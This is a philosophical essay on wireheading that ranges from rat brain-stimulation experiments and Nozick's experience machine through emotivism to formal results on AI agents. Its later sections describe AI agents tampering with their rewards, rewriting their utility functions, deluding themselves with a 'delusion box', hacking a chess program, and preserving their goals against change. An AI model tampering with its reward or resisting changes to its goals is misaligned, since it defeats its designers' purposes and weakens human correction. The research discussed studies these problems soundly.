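# Why "wireheading, boo" does not persuade someone who feels no aversion, and what a better argument would need

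## What is wireheading, and who asks why it would be bad?

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, for instance with an electrode in the brain, instead of through the events that normally cause it. A wirehead would feel the enjoyment of a meal without eating one, and pride in a piece of work without doing it. No one has yet built a version that gives a person lasting bliss, so most of the argument is about whether there would be anything wrong with choosing the procedure if it worked perfectly. Many people immediately feel that there would be, but others don't feel this and ask for a reason.

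### The rats at McGill

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal implanted electrodes in rats' brains and observed how the animals responded to electrical stimulation. According to Olds's account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, they planned to explore a part of the midbrain involved in sleep. A team at Yale had recently found a site where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever behaviour triggered it, and Olds and Milner also wanted to know whether an animal might seek stimulation at another site.

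According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds put one rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the area where it had received the last shock. He then gave shocks only in that area, and went home sure that he had made a real discovery.

Olds and Milner then ran formal tests in a Skinner box, a chamber where an animal can reward itself with a simple movement while the experimenter counts the movements. The electrodes stayed in permanently, so the rat could move freely, and each press of a lever sent a short pulse to its brain. They published the result that December in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats would press continually for nothing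 but a pulse to a region called the septal area, and the two men took this as evidence of a reward centre in the brain. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* traces the word to these experiments. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard calls the 1954 article "the original wireheading paper".

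### One word for several situations

The core case of wireheading is direct stimulation of the brain, which doesn't require a false belief. The rat pressing the lever isn't tricked into thinking it has food, and a person with a perfected electrode could know exactly where the bliss came from.

Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a different device in *The Experience Machine*, a tank in which a person floats with electrodes attached to the brain while neuropsychologists supply experiences such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two, and believes while inside that it is all really happening. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out for their sake. Nozick thought that people would refuse because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing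 them, and because they want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. He added that the machine limits its user to a reality no deeper than what people can construct.

The machine gives a person a varied but false life, while wireheading may give only pleasure. A person can object to one without objecting to the other. In a 2011 online discussion of wireheading, one contributor had negligible misgivings about entering a simulated life, provided that it erased no memories and let real people meet inside it, but found a state of pure pleasure more repellent. Someone who objects only to deception would object to the machine but not to an electrode that gives pleasure without deceiving anyone.

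People also use the word for artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, its reward, and training pushes that number up. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program will learn to win, but a much more capable one might find that it can alter its own sensors so that they always report the maximum. Hibbard discusses a 2011 version of this by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to raise its observed reward. They showed that reinforcement learning agents will use it. Hibbard regards this as a precise analogy to the rat, whose lever also raised its reward directly, but he notes that the analogy cannot be as precise for agents that have no reward signal.

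The analogy to a person is even looser. We need not suppose that the chess program enjoys its number. The program has defeated the purpose of its designers, who wanted it to play chess, but it hasn't violated its own specification, whereas a person who takes the electrode may be giving up things he himself cared about. Results about such agents show what a system built to maximise a signal will do, but not whether bliss would be good for a person.

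Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* defines the term narrowly as the artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure. It also gives an expanded sense, which covers any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by directly maximising a good feeling while failing to realise what people value. The expanded sense is useful for discussing heroin, cigarettes and gambling together, but it assumes that wireheading is bad, which the narrow sense leaves open.

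### Wanting and liking

Olds interpreted an animal's pressing a lever 5,000 times an hour as a sign of great pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, a 2024 review, recounts that later researchers came to doubt this interpretation. They distinguish wanting, which is being driven to seek a thing, from liking, which is enjoying it once it comes. The two usually occur together, so telling them apart in an experiment requires a measure of enjoyment that does not depend on how hard the animal will work.

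The standard measure of liking is the taste reactivity test. The experimenter runs a sweet or bitter solution into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to seek it, and observes the rat's face and body. Rats move their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet and show disgust when they taste something bitter. Human infants and other primates share many of these reactions. The experimenter can then interfere with the brain and see which behaviour changes. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain play a large part in making a rat work for food, but destroying them does not reduce its liking reactions to sugar.

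*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, by the psychologist Kent Berridge (2018), describes the liking system as a small network of "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting opioids or some related chemicals into a hotspot doubles or triples liking reactions, which dopamine never does. The same injections just outside a hotspot can still produce intense wanting, sometimes while reducing liking. Researchers are still mapping the network, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, a study from March 2026, reports a hotspot in a region that handles smell.

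This matters for the lever-pressing rats because most of the electrodes in the studies that followed sat in the lateral hypothalamus, where the current indirectly activated the dopamine system. Berridge notes that when experimenters gave the stimulation without requiring a lever press, rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after young. Psychologists at the time expected a rewarding current to reduce an animal's appetites, but this one increased them. Human patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges to have sex or to drink, and they too pressed a button for the stimulation. Berridge concludes that the electrodes certainly caused wanting but may not have caused much liking.

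Rats can't report what they feel, so the inference is indirect. Reports from people mostly support the same conclusion. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop or have sex, apparently without enjoying these things any more than before. The evidence from human brain stimulation is more mixed. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave patients a belt with three or four buttons, each connected to a different electrode. He said that they did not press constantly as the rats had, and that the stimulation produced a big response only when they were depressed. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a LessWrong post of March 2011, finds wanting and even an unpleasant nervousness in the transcripts of such sessions, but also a few cases in which the stimulation did produce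 liking.

Yvain's *Are wireheads happy?* warns that a person could find a black-market brain surgeon, have the wire put in, and end up with no happiness at all, only an overwhelming desire to keep the circuit running. This is a good reason to avoid the electrodes of the 1950s but a weak reason to reject wireheading as such, because the problem is where the wire goes. Someone who knew where the hotspots were would aim for those instead. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nothing suggests that we couldn't find a form of wireheading that does create pleasure.

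### The question from muflax

In June 2011 a user named muflax posted a challenge titled "Why No Wireheading?" on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Many of the site's contributors had argued against wireheading. He had collected their arguments, searched elsewhere for others, and could not see how any of them worked.

muflax meant wireheading in the strict sense, a procedure that identifies all of the brain's reward circuitry and stimulates it directly. The site's word for the result was "orgasmium", roughly a person reduced to nothing but bliss. By "reward" he meant any enjoyable feeling, excitement as much as bliss, so if an objector says that people also need some other feeling, the procedure would stimulate that too. When a commenter brought up wanting and liking, muflax answered that the procedure would also supply the sensation of having one's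 wants fulfilled, so the wirehead would not be left craving. He also set aside technical objections to particular devices unless they showed that wireheading was impossible, so Yvain's warning about the brain surgeon does not answer his question.

He ranked the arguments from weak to very weak. One was that people can enjoy an activity while wanting to stop, or carry on with one they don't enjoy. He could not remember either happening to him, and suspected that people who report it have wrongly predicted what they would find rewarding. Another was that people think about distant matters in terms of complicated achievements in the world, and about immediate ones more simply and hedonistically, and that the distant self is the true one. He asked why it should be, since the opposite is equally plausible. He answered "so what?" to the argument that embracing wireheading is not socially acceptable.

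He complained that most of the arguments beg the question by using a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. For example, the objection that a wirehead's happiness has no connection to anything real only counts against wireheading for someone who cares about that connection, and he was asking why he should. He thought the other arguments relied on intuition pumps, which are stories designed to provoke a gut reaction, and he felt no such reaction. He distrusted these stories anyway, because people change their answers when details that shouldn't matter are changed.

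Behind this lay a more basic puzzlement about the word "valuing". Objectors say that they value things outside their own heads terminally, meaning for their own sake. Muflax asked how they know this, and how they would find out if they were mistaken or had made up the explanation after the fact. To him, they sounded like someone who reports feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost, having sensed something odd and attached a very specific claim to it. In his own case, he found predictions about which actions would bring reward, and corrections when the predictions failed. If he wanted something and then got no rewarding feeling from it, he would conclude that he was bad at predicting, not that he had valued it for its own sake.

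In the replies, muflax said that he was deliberately suspending judgment, so he wasn't quite an advocate of wireheading. He could see good arguments for it and none against, but people whose opinions he respected rejected it, and he took that as a sign that he was missing something. He found the prospect about as nice as a complicated universe full of diverse beings, and a good deal simpler. He seems to have disagreed with others partly because he compared wireheading to different things. One commenter pictured it as a dictatorship of the unconscious mind over the conscious one. muflax, who had some experience of deep meditation and lucid dreams, had thought first of liberation from suffering, and the loss of conscious control did not bother him at all.

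He also said that either of two arguments would change his mind. The first is an argument for keeping complex values, even if a private simulated world for each person would satisfy them. The second is an argument that things outside the head matter, so that no simulation could suffice. The first would rule out the electrode but not Nozick's machine, while the second would rule out both.

When muflax asked for a reason to think wireheading is bad, several commenters took him to be asking something else. One restated the question as "Are we wrong?" and answered that he was not. He may well have been entitled to say so, but his confidence in refusing wireheading does not by itself give muflax that reason.

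## What does saying "boo" to wireheading establish?

One commenter in muflax's thread felt some revulsion at wireheading but had no idea what it might be based on. This is bare aversion, a negative reaction with no further reason behind it. In the 1930s two philosophers argued that moral judgments in general are much closer to bare aversion than they look. Their theory, emotivism, is useful here even to someone who rejects it, because they worked out in some detail how expressing such a reaction can and can't affect a hearer.

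### Moral words as expressions of attitude

Emotivism, often called the boo-hurrah theory, is the view that moral sentences express attitudes instead of stating facts. A. J. Ayer puts it bluntly in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He thinks someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds no fact and works like a tone of horror. The general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" then has no factual content, and Ayer rewrites it as "Stealing money!!". Schroeder (2012) writes in *Frege–Geach problem* that, on this view, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common".

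Ayer thinks that "stealing is wrong" expresses the speaker's disapproval without asserting that he disapproves. "I disapprove of stealing" does assert it, and is true if he disapproves and false if he doesn't. Ayer compares moral judgments to a bored tone of voice. A person can say "I am bored", or he can show it by his tone and gestures while talking about something else, without asserting anything about his boredom. In the same way, "boo" expresses an aversion to wireheading while "I don't want to be a wirehead" reports one, and people easily switch from one to the other.

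The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), was more interested in the listener. He held that people use moral words mainly to influence each other, and said that older theories differed from his own as describing a desert differs from irrigating it. If a man tells a friend not to steal and the friend replies, "Yes, I can see that you disapprove", the man has failed, because he wanted the friend to disapprove too. Stevenson also imagined a mother who tells her children that they all like to be neat. She says this to make it true, and wouldn't bother if she already believed it.

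Both men left room for argument about morals, up to a point. Suppose one person wants to go to the cinema and another to the symphony. The first mentions that Garbo is in the film, and the second answers that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each reason is a fact, but it only works on someone who likes Garbo or Toscanini. Stevenson called this a disagreement in interest, now usually called a disagreement in attitude. It often rests on a disagreement in belief, in which case the facts can end it. But he also described two men arguing about a public dole who know all of its consequences. The sympathetic one thinks the dole is good, and the cold one thinks it is bad. Stevenson thought no rational method could settle their disagreement.

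People disagree about some of the facts of wireheading, such as whether the wirehead would be left craving. But suppose muflax and an objector agree on all of them. The procedure works, nothing goes wrong afterwards, and the wirehead feels complete bliss and never again takes an interest in anything outside his own head. Only the objector shudders, even though neither of them has missed a fact.

The participants disagreed about why they disagreed. muflax supposed that his critics were relying on hidden assumptions that he could assess once someone spelled them out. One of them replied that there was probably no such hidden knowledge and that they simply valued different things. muflax found this hard to believe. He said that people all run on essentially the same hardware, so he expected wireheading to be right either for everyone or for no one. Shared hardware doesn't seem to me enough to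 infer shared attitudes, since Stevenson's sympathetic man and his cold one belong to the same species and have different attitudes.

### How "boo" works on a hearer

According to *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, emotivists claim that moral talk works because people are susceptible to the emotions others express in front of them. Stevenson remarks that it is difficult to disapprove of something when another person is enthusiastic about it. Presumably it is just as difficult to stay cheerful about something when everyone else is wincing at it. He adds that nobody can come to like something just by trying. The influence has to work by suggestion, and it works best when the hearer attends to the object rather than to his own feelings.

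Single words can do this too. Stevenson's example is a man who refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid". "Elderly spinster" would have described her equally well, but she would have been less likely to suspect him of encouraging contempt for her. "Wireheading" is like "old maid", since it suggests a skull with a wire going into it. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that tries to make a good case for the idea, complains that the concept tends to stop conversations. If someone's aversion faded when the same procedure was called "lasting contentment", some of it was a reaction to the word.

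Stevenson saw nothing shameful in this sort of influence. The sympathetic man might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man begins to care about them, and Stevenson thought that people's characters grow through such contact. Someone could try the same with muflax by describing a wirehead who smiles at the wall while his daughter tells him she is getting married. But muflax distrusts intuition pumps like this one. His critic answered that they are sometimes the only arguments available, and that he himself would probably need a powerful one to be converted to wireheading.

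The critic may be right about that, but it also shows the limits of the method. If the story about the daughter worked, muflax would feel the aversion but would still have nothing to tell the next person who lacked it. A lovely enough description of bliss might also win the objector over to wireheading. Stevenson's own example of a persuader is a munitions maker who calls war good, and who might insist on it more strongly if he found that few people agreed.

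When persuasion fails too, Ayer expects people to say their opponent has a distorted or undeveloped moral sense. He thinks this means only that the opponent has different values, and he calls the last resort "mere abuse". muflax's thread was mostly polite, but one commenter described resistance to wireheading as a matter of good character.

Exclamations also raise a logical problem, which P. T. Geach set out in *Assertion* (1965), drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege. Geach imagines a father who reasons that if doing a thing is bad, then getting your little brother to do it is bad. He concludes that since tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment it is bad too. This argument is valid only if "bad" means the same thing each time. But the father isn't condemning anything in the "if" sentence, so the meaning of "bad" can't just be the act of condemning. "If wireheading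 is bad, then paying for someone else's is bad" makes sense, but it stops making sense if "boo to wireheading" replaces "wireheading is bad". Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, uses an invented sentence, "Bob is hiyo", whose main function is to greet Bob, and notes that it is hard to see what "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton" would mean.

Emotivism's successors have devoted much of their recent work to trying to answer this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*. Many of the answers that Woods surveys explain logical inconsistency as a clash between attitudes, such as approving and disapproving of the same act. If one of them succeeds, the word "bad" can express an attitude and still appear in a valid argument. That would help emotivists, but a bare "boo" would still not be a premise, so someone who wants to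 argue with muflax has to replace it with a sentence.

### What "I don't want it" could mean

People usually express their aversion to wireheading by saying "I don't want it". They may mean this as a report about themselves, as a claim that wireheading is bad, or as a reason for muflax not to want it either, but only the report follows from their aversion.

Saying "boo" to wireheading can be a true report of the speaker's aversion, and it can justify the speaker's own refusal. Nobody has to prove anything before declining brain surgery. The critic who defended intuition pumps also defended this kind of response. He conceded that "I don't want it" may not be very persuasive, and that saying it even has a social drawback, because it sounds like a refusal to go on discussing the matter. But he thought it could still express a valid position, and said that people know what they want in the same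 way as they know what they feel. He was right, if the position is the speaker's own refusal. Someone who dislikes olives can leave them on the plate without giving a further reason, but the dislike doesn't show that there is anything wrong with olives, and an aversion to wireheading doesn't show that there is anything wrong with wireheading.

To get from the report to the claim that wireheading is bad, the speaker needs another premise, perhaps that whatever he values is valuable. In another online argument about goals, one participant complained that people tend to assume this premise without defending it, and that it is exactly what the wirehead rejects. The premise also proves too much, because if wanting a thing made it valuable, a machine that wanted only paperclips would make paperclips valuable, and anyone who longed for the electrode would make wireheading good. Ayer points out that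 a man can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is bad, and it seems he can also admit that he recoils from something harmless.

An emotivist would say that there is nothing to infer here, because "wireheading is bad" only expresses the same feeling as "boo". That doesn't help the objector, because if the emotivist is right, muflax learns nothing more from the claim than he learned from "boo".

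One person's report of an aversion can occasionally give another person a reason to act. If muflax had a wife he cared about, and she hated the idea of his becoming a wirehead, he would have a reason not to do it. But she could give him the same kind of reason not to buy a motorcycle, so her aversion wouldn't show that anything was wrong with wireheading in particular. Strangers on a forum can't give him even this kind of reason. Their aversion might be evidence of something because so many of them share it, but that argument depends on how many people have the feeling, not on any one person's having it.

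Being certain that wireheading is bad doesn't give someone who feels no aversion a reason to agree. When moralists say they simply know their judgments are correct, Ayer replies that people who disagree may "know" the same about their own. muflax told the commenter who was sure of his refusal to wirehead that he was only trying to understand him, not convince him.

### The pill that Yudkowsky would not take

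The best-known attempt to say more than "boo" is *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with his meeting Greg Stock, a futurist who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other. They didn't dispute what the pill would do, so their disagreement was almost purely one of attitude.

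Yudkowsky does give arguments, mainly against the idea that people want everything else for the sake of happiness. He describes taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. Feeling less pain is one result, but it needn't be his only reason for taking the pill, or even the most important one. Likewise, showing that happiness plays a part in most decisions, or even that it is the most important consideration in all of them, does not show that it is the only one. He adds that if happiness were the only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how people can care about others for their own sake, and not just for the warm glow of having helped them.

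He then says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever saw them, so experience matters to him. But he wouldn't enter a simulated world and fall in love with someone who wasn't really there, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was a simulation. A discovery has full value for him only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. He also cares whether people reached their happiness by their own efforts. He concludes that he has many terminal values, including art, science, love and freedom, that none reduces to another, and that he is "okay with that".

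This works as an answer to Stock because it shows that a person can coherently want things other than happiness, and that for such a person the fun of the pill doesn't settle whether to take it. But it gives muflax little reason to reject wireheading. Yudkowsky says that turning into a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential, but muflax would see a waste only if he already cared whether that potential was really fulfilled. Yudkowsky openly says that he values fulfilling it and that the vat doesn't appeal to him.

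One reader replied that Yudkowsky had stopped the chain of reasons arbitrarily, and that ending an inquiry is not the same as having a terminal value. Someone who can't say why he values discovery may value it for its own sake, or he may just have run out of insight into himself. He would have nothing more to say in either case, so we can't tell which is true from his silence.

The reader then offered to continue the chain. If Yudkowsky values something that others don't, it must be because valuing it makes him happy. This is much weaker. The reader admitted that happiness might be the last link by definition and not by evidence, and if "happiness" is just a name for wherever the reasons end, then Yudkowsky can accept the name and go on refusing the pill. (The reader normally wouldn't take it either, and regarded changing one's thoughts with chemicals as a form of suicide.)

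Another reader pointed out that a person can coherently think he wouldn't take the pill, because of his psychology, and also that he should take it, because it would make his life go better. So Yudkowsky could be right about what he values and still have to show that refusing is wise.

### Four tests for an argument

It is easy to write a valid argument against wireheading. If a pleasure is worth having only when it responds to something real, then the wirehead's pleasure isn't worth having. But muflax complained that this begs the question.

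Whether the argument begs the question depends partly on who hears it. The critic who defended "I don't want it" said that most of the arguments on muflax's list were aimed at people who already prefer real achievements to pleasure but are confused about wireheading. Such a person might wonder whether the electrode would give him everything he wants, and he can learn from the argument why it wouldn't.

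Ayer says that if a man already condemns every act of a certain type, we can argue with him by showing that the act in question belongs to that type. He must then condemn it too, or give up his principle. Ayer thought that nobody could argue about the principles themselves. Many philosophers disagree, but they too have to start from something the listener can follow. This suggests four tests for an argument against wireheading addressed to muflax.

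1. He can accept the premises before he accepts the conclusion. They can be news to him, such as a fact about the brain or a consequence of something he believes. But their only support can't be an aversion that he doesn't feel.

2. The conclusion follows from them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that pleasure is a method for getting us to seek out certain behaviours, and that seeking happiness as an end in itself is usually destructive. muflax could agree about where pleasure came from and still ask why he should use it for its original purpose. As someone replied to that commenter, the evolutionary function of happiness is one issue and the meaning that people assign to it is another.

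3. It applies to wireheading itself and not only to a faulty device. Yvain's warning about the black-market surgeon fails this test.

4. It doesn't condemn ordinary pleasures too. Suppose the objection is that the wirehead's bliss achieves nothing. A hot bath may achieve nothing either, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes it bad. The objector can answer that a bath ends and that the bather then gets on with his life, but in that case he is objecting to the permanence of wireheading, or to what it crowds out, and he needs an argument about that. He would also have to say what is wrong with an electrode that switches itself off after twenty minutes.

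## Can an agent's current values settle the question?

A wirehead would presumably be glad to be one, but opponents of wireheading reply that someone deciding whether to change himself should judge the change by the values he has now, not the values it would give him. Hibbard uses this argument to explain why he doesn't become a meth addict. He expects that the drug would alter his motives, so that he would stop caring about his health and his relations with his wife. He cares about both now, so addiction looks bad to him, even if it would look fine once he was addicted.

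This is a much better answer than "boo" because it gives a reason and explains why the wirehead's contentment needn't count in favour of the procedure. The rule doesn't beg the question, since muflax can accept it before deciding anything about wireheading. But if he accepts it, he has to apply it to his own values.

### The paperclip maximiser

A commenter in muflax's thread illustrated the rule with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It uses its model of the world to predict how many paperclips would result from each option, then picks the option with the highest number. Suppose one option is to overwrite its own estimate of the number of paperclips with some absurdly large figure. The machine can predict that it would end up with an enormous estimate, but it scores the option by how many paperclips there would actually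 be. Editing the estimate makes no paperclips, so the machine rejects the option.

muflax replied that this depends on the design. A cruder machine, a sort of thermostat for paperclips, would push its internal count up by any available means, and it would happily edit the count. He agreed that an agent could in principle be the kind that declines, but he saw no evidence that people are. The commenter answered that a mind unable to separate its estimates from reality couldn't think abstractly at all, and people plainly can. muflax was unmoved, because being able to tell two things apart doesn't mean caring about the difference. He can tell hundreds of monospace fonts apart, and he doesn't expect to find fonts among his terminal values.

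muflax seems to be right about this. Like Yudkowsky's answer to Stock, the example shows that an agent can coherently care about more than its own state, but it leaves open which kind of agent muflax is. The commenter more or less conceded this. He said he could no more make muflax value something than he could make a rock value it, and that the most he could do was convince him that he was allowed to value something other than wireheading.

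### Why an agent would keep its goals

The paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop wanting paperclips for the same reason it refuses to corrupt its estimate. Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it. He imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it used to want, so a book-loving agent that foresaw the change would guard against it.

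Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that measures how long the function stored inside the agent equals zero. An agent short of memory might delete part of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a taste for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its opponent, since a threat is more credible from someone who would enjoy carrying it out. In all three cases, the agent changes its values because the change serves its current values.

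Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this. His agent can replace its whole way of choosing actions, including its utility function, but it scores each replacement by its current utility function. He showed that it never makes a replacement if it changes only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. A replacement that scored higher would contradict the definition of the agent's current way of choosing, which always picks the highest-scoring option.

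### Three ways to score a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would behave as Omohundro predicts. In their model, an agent alternates forever between acting and receiving an observation. With each action it can also replace its utility function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the history so far. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so utility one step later counts γ times as much, two steps later γ² times as much, and so on.

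Let u₁ be the agent's current utility function, u₂ the one it will have after its next action, and h₁, h₂ and h₃ the histories after one, two and three steps. Each of the three agents below maximises the expected value of a sum.

| Agent | The sum | Whose later actions it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … | its present self's |
| Ignorant | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | its present self's |
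| Realistic | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | its changed self's |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the values it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent uses its current values but overlooks that changing itself would change what it later does. The realistic agent also uses its current values, and it knows that an agent with new values will act on them. "Hedonistic" is a technical label here, since the agent needn't feel pleasure or care about it. It only wants to be in a state where it rates its situation highly.

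Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each. Theorem 14 is about the hedonistic agent, which does best by giving itself a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Each term in the sum is then at its maximum, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, and nothing the agent could achieve in the world would give a higher total. After the change, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, except perhaps to survive and keep its perfect score.

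By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself because it predicts the same future either way, so it may damage itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer has modified itself in this sense.

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. The agent may alter itself, but every later version will act as well by the standard of u₁ as the original would have. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act badly, by that standard, after some particular observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so the expected total is strictly lower with this successor than with one that carries on as before. It therefore rejects the bad successor, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that lets it compute faster.

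In the paper's chess example, an agent plays through a text interface and receives a reward that depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic agent enters the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would be satisfied with any move and would play worse.

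Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since they define its score as the expected utility under that function. By Theorem 16, all of the agent's later versions will also do well by that function. The theorem doesn't restrict what the function is, so the proof works equally well whether the agent wants chess victories, paperclips or bliss.

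### Does rationality require judging by current values?

The hedonistic agent makes no error of calculation, so someone might ask why it ought to use its current values instead. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that rationality in choosing means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take them, it no longer has the goal. The example in the online debate over the paper is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. According to Southan, she fails relative to "the goal" but never relative to "her goal", since she had already given it up when she declined.

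A critic in the same debate replied by simplifying one of the authors' own cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up something she needs to get one.

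The critic has the better argument about Marian, because she wants a blue wall, and losing interest won't turn the wall blue. Ronya's case is less clear. Some people want cake only while they feel like cake, and they lose nothing if the feeling goes away. If someone's interest in his hobbies were like this, an electrode could remove it without any loss by his current values. Hibbard's concern for his wife is presumably more like Marian's wish. He wants her to be well whether or not he goes on wanting it.

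Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's desires determine what he ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, even a madman ought to intend whatever serves his mad desires on a desire-based theory, but presumably not on a value-based one. An opponent of wireheading who holds a value-based theory could tell muflax to refuse the electrode regardless of what muflax wants. But the opponent would no longer be appealing to muflax's current values, and would have to show that what muflax is neglecting is valuable.

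### Wireheading with one's values intact

The theorems are about agents that rewrite their own values. Everitt and colleagues don't call this wireheading, a term they keep for agents that tamper with the evidence or reward coming in from their environment. The chess agent's original utility function returns its latest reward. A realistic version of this agent won't replace that function, but as Everitt and colleagues admit in a footnote, the result doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to give a high reward for lost games. It wouldn't need to change its values to do this, since they already favour high reward.

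Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility depends on the register's value, it can skip the chess and increment the register, which he compares to a rat pressing the lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. This shortcut doesn't work if the robot's utility depends on games won in the world.

Later work treats the two problems separately. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) recommends that an agent simulate the likely results of its plans and evaluate them by its current or initial reward function, and calls this an "elegant solution" to the problem of agents rewriting the function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops the same rule but treats tampering with the function's inputs as a further problem with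 its own solutions. In its running example, an agent is rewarded for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The agent might rewrite the function so that rocks count as diamonds, or it might feed the function false information about what is in the goal area. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function has no motive to rewrite it, but may still have a motive to supply the false information.

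A permanent electrode would probably change a person's values as well as his pleasures, since he would lose interest in everything else. An electrode that switches itself off after twenty minutes might leave his values unchanged. Hibbard's objection to meth doesn't apply to the temporary electrode, because he would still care about his wife afterward. Whether to use it then depends on how much he wants twenty minutes of bliss and what else he could do with the time.

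Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies the case where an agent leaves its values alone but tampers with its inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent writes for it. The paper considers four agents with different aims.

- The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using it, at the latest, when it puts the probability above 1/(2−r). For r = 0.5 this is two-thirds.
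- The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by what it observes. It programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It has the box produce something monotonous.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it looks for surprises. The box would cut it off from the world outside, which has more to teach it. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal agent of this kind would not use the box consistently.

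None of these agents alters its utility function or misunderstands it. Each acts on what it wants, which leads three of them to delude themselves and the knowledge-seeking agent mostly to decline. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but note that this agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to the human case.

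Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give an even simpler case, their Example 23. In their setup, each state of the world s includes a delusion function dₛ, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. If the agent is undeluded, dₛ leaves the reward unchanged. An agent with the utility function u(s) = dₛ(u′(s)), where u′(s) is the true reward, can get a utility of 1 by choosing the delusion that always returns 1, whatever the true reward is. The agent chooses to delude itself even though it judges by its current values and knows exactly what it is doing.

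The same paper proves, in Theorem 22, that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the rest of the state and not on dₛ. The proof takes three lines, because a quantity that doesn't appear in the utility function drops out of the sum. Everitt and Hutter connect this with Nozick's experience machine: an agent that maximises reward would enter, and one that maximises a utility function over states of the world would not. (Example 23 shows that they need to add that the function must ignore delusions.)

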